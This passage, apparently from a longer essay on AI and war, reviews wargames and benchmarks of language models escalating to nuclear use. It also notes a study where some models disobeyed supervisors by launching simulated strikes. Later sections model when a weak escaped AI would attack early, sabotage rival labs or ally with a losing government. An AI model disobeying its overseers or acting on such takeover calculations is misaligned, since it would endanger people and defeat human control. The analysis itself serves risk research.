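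The post also points out that even the most aggressive model took actions at or above tactical nuclear use no more than 11 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the alarming figure of 95 per cent, because a single use by either side was enough for a game to count. An average game had about 31 actions. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 96 per cent of games would include one:

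1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96.

The headline figure therefore depends as much on how many decisions a crisis contains as on how aggressive each decision is. This is still concerning, because real crises also contain many decisions.

League and Dawson (2026) got a different result in their own game, described in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them choose their own aims and describe their moves freely instead of picking from a list. The players avoided war in the first version and in a second, where one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only in a third version, where the analysts instructed one side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

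League and Dawson suggest that the aims models are given in a game may explain the escalation better than the models' own tendencies. They ran each version only a few times, and their set-up differed from Payne's in more than one way, so they don't claim to have shown this. If they are right, there would still be a danger, because a state that uses AI in a war will give it objectives, but the danger would depend more on what commanders asked for.

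An AI system's training data may also affect how it conducts war. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons and keep their doubts private. A model trained on this record would expect leaders to be more willing to escalate than they are. League and Dawson saw an extreme case of learned habit in a set of Napoleonic games, where the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened before.

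A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. The test did not replicate Payne's experiment, because each question stood alone, with no opponent, score or history.

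The two results may be closer than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one nuclear strike in 31 independent decisions would be about 45 per cent. Decisions in a real crisis are not independent, but a low rate per answer is less reassuring when leaders consult an AI adviser all day.

The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 per cent), which could partly reflect real differences in doctrine.

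*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested nine models on the same crisis scenario in different languages. Only one side had nuclear weapons, and launching them was always the winning move. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

None of these experiments can show how a real command would behave. Payne and Jensen's group had no human players for comparison, and the models had no superiors, allies or families. Panda and Reddie argue that such games provide evidence about AI models, not human leaders. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and Payne reports that it found the models significantly more aggressive. Together, the experiments suggest that a model's restraint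 in one setting is weak evidence of its restraint in another, but they don't show that AI is bound to escalate.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Israel, which does not acknowledge having them, and North Korea have not. The 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi is based on the same principle.

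These pledges cover the decision itself better than the information behind it. Leaders could keep their promise and still rely on AI to assess whether an attack was under way, what the enemy intended and which responses were available. The American military is already moving in this direction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy that uses AI to organise and analyse battlefield information for commanders. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications into the same system.

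A person in the chain of command helps only if he can disagree with the machine. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles and partly because he distrusted the new system. An officer today might find it harder to disagree with an AI that had been right for years and could fluently answer each of his doubts.

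Rivals would also struggle to check that a state was keeping its pledge of human control. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty measured neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. But no instrument can measure whether a president is making a decision or merely approving an AI system's recommendation. A state that suspected a rival of automating its response might feel pressure to automate its own.

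Human control also depends on the AI obeying orders. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 models tested disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching simulated nuclear strikes. A real arsenal has physical safeguards that a simulation lacks, but the result is a reason not to assume that AIs will be as obedient as those Turchin describes.

### Why a weak AI might act early

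An independent AI that is only slightly stronger than people may attack despite poor chances, rather than wait until it could win, if it expects somebody else to destroy its chances altogether. Sotala called this scenario the "wars of the desperate AIs".

If an AI has a 10 per cent chance of success now and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year, it seems better to wait. But if there is also an 80 per cent chance that another AI will move first and end its hopes, waiting is worth only

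0.2 × 0.4 = 8 per cent,

so it acts now. More generally, if p is its chance now, q is its chance later and r is the risk that somebody else moves first, it should act now when

p > (1 − r) × q.

With these figures, the AI should act if the risk is above 75 per cent, which is a high threshold. If its rivals also have only a 10 per cent chance of success, none of them is likely to win within the year. Its makers are a more plausible threat, because they might replace it with a newer model or respond to another AI's failed revolt by searching every data centre for others. If the AI can't improve itself, its chance of success might not rise at all, and then even a small risk would favour acting now.

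Many attempts that are each unlikely to succeed can together pose a serious danger. If ten AIs each made an independent attempt with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 65 per cent. Even failed attempts could do great harm. But each failure would warn people, so later attempts would probably have worse odds.

AIs in this position might fight one another before they fought governments. Turchin and Denkenberger thought that stopping rival AI projects would be more urgent for an AI than disarming states, because a rival AI could be a much harder opponent. The AI might erase a rival team's hard drives, insert errors into the team's code or frighten its researchers with late-night phone calls. To the public, this could look like unrelated crimes and technical failures.

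The AIs could also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack. Cooperation would be harder if each AI aimed to rule, since any that gained an advantage could turn on its partners.

### Whether AI and humanity would go to war

Simon Goldstein examined the third kind of war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He applied the bargaining theory of war to AI with broadly human abilities, which is close to mildly superintelligent AI, and argued that deals between AIs and people would be especially likely to fail.

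One reason is poor information. AI's abilities are hard to measure and its inner workings are hard to interpret, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same facts. Another is the commitment problem, which arises because AI's power may grow in sudden jumps. Goldstein also thought the two sides would lack focal points, obvious stopping places that enemies can settle on without negotiating. Armies can stop at a river or an old border, but there may be no equivalent for an AI spread across thousands of computers.

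The argument about sudden jumps is weaker in this scenario, where people are more likely than an escaped AI to become powerful enough to break their promises. The argument about information still applies in full, and an AI of uneven ability might be even harder to judge than a uniformly strong one.

Weakness also gives an AI a reason to settle. Let v be what it would gain from a deal, as a fraction of what it would gain from winning, and let k be the chance that people keep their word. If a broken deal and a failed attack both leave it with nothing, it should prefer the deal when

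k × v > p,

where p is its chance of winning. For the AI with a 10 per cent chance, a deal worth 30 per cent of victory is good enough if people are more than one-third likely to honour it. An AI with a 90 per cent chance of winning would refuse the same deal even if it trusted people completely. In this respect, a mildly superintelligent AI is easier to make peace with than a vastly superior one, although one that cared only about total control would put little value on any deal.

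Turchin and Denkenberger quote Benson-Tilsen and Soares's conclusion that rational agents will trade only as long as trading gains them more than taking resources by force. A mildly superintelligent AI would be worse off after a war that killed the people it depends on, and it can earn money by working for them instead. But if a war did break out, Turchin and Denkenberger expect it to be more violent the smaller the difference in power, since a vastly superior AI could disarm its enemies almost without a fight.

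People could make peace more attractive to AIs. Goldstein and Peter Salib have proposed giving AIs legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue, so that they could profit from trade and rely on courts to enforce their deals. Goldstein's paper on war also recommends better measurement of AIs' abilities, limits on how fast those abilities grow, AI designs that resemble people more closely, and a role for AIs in democratic politics. These measures also carry risks. For example, an AI that could own property could legally buy the computers, robots and private sites it would need for a later attack.

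An independent AI could also avoid fighting all of humanity by joining one side of an existing human conflict. Turchin and Denkenberger expected military AI projects to have an advantage in the early stages if they cooperated with people. A government losing a war might accept help from an AI it did not control, and supply the protection and electricity the AI could not get for itself. Its enemies would see an ordinary war between states, and might offer the government terms without realising that the AI also had to agree.
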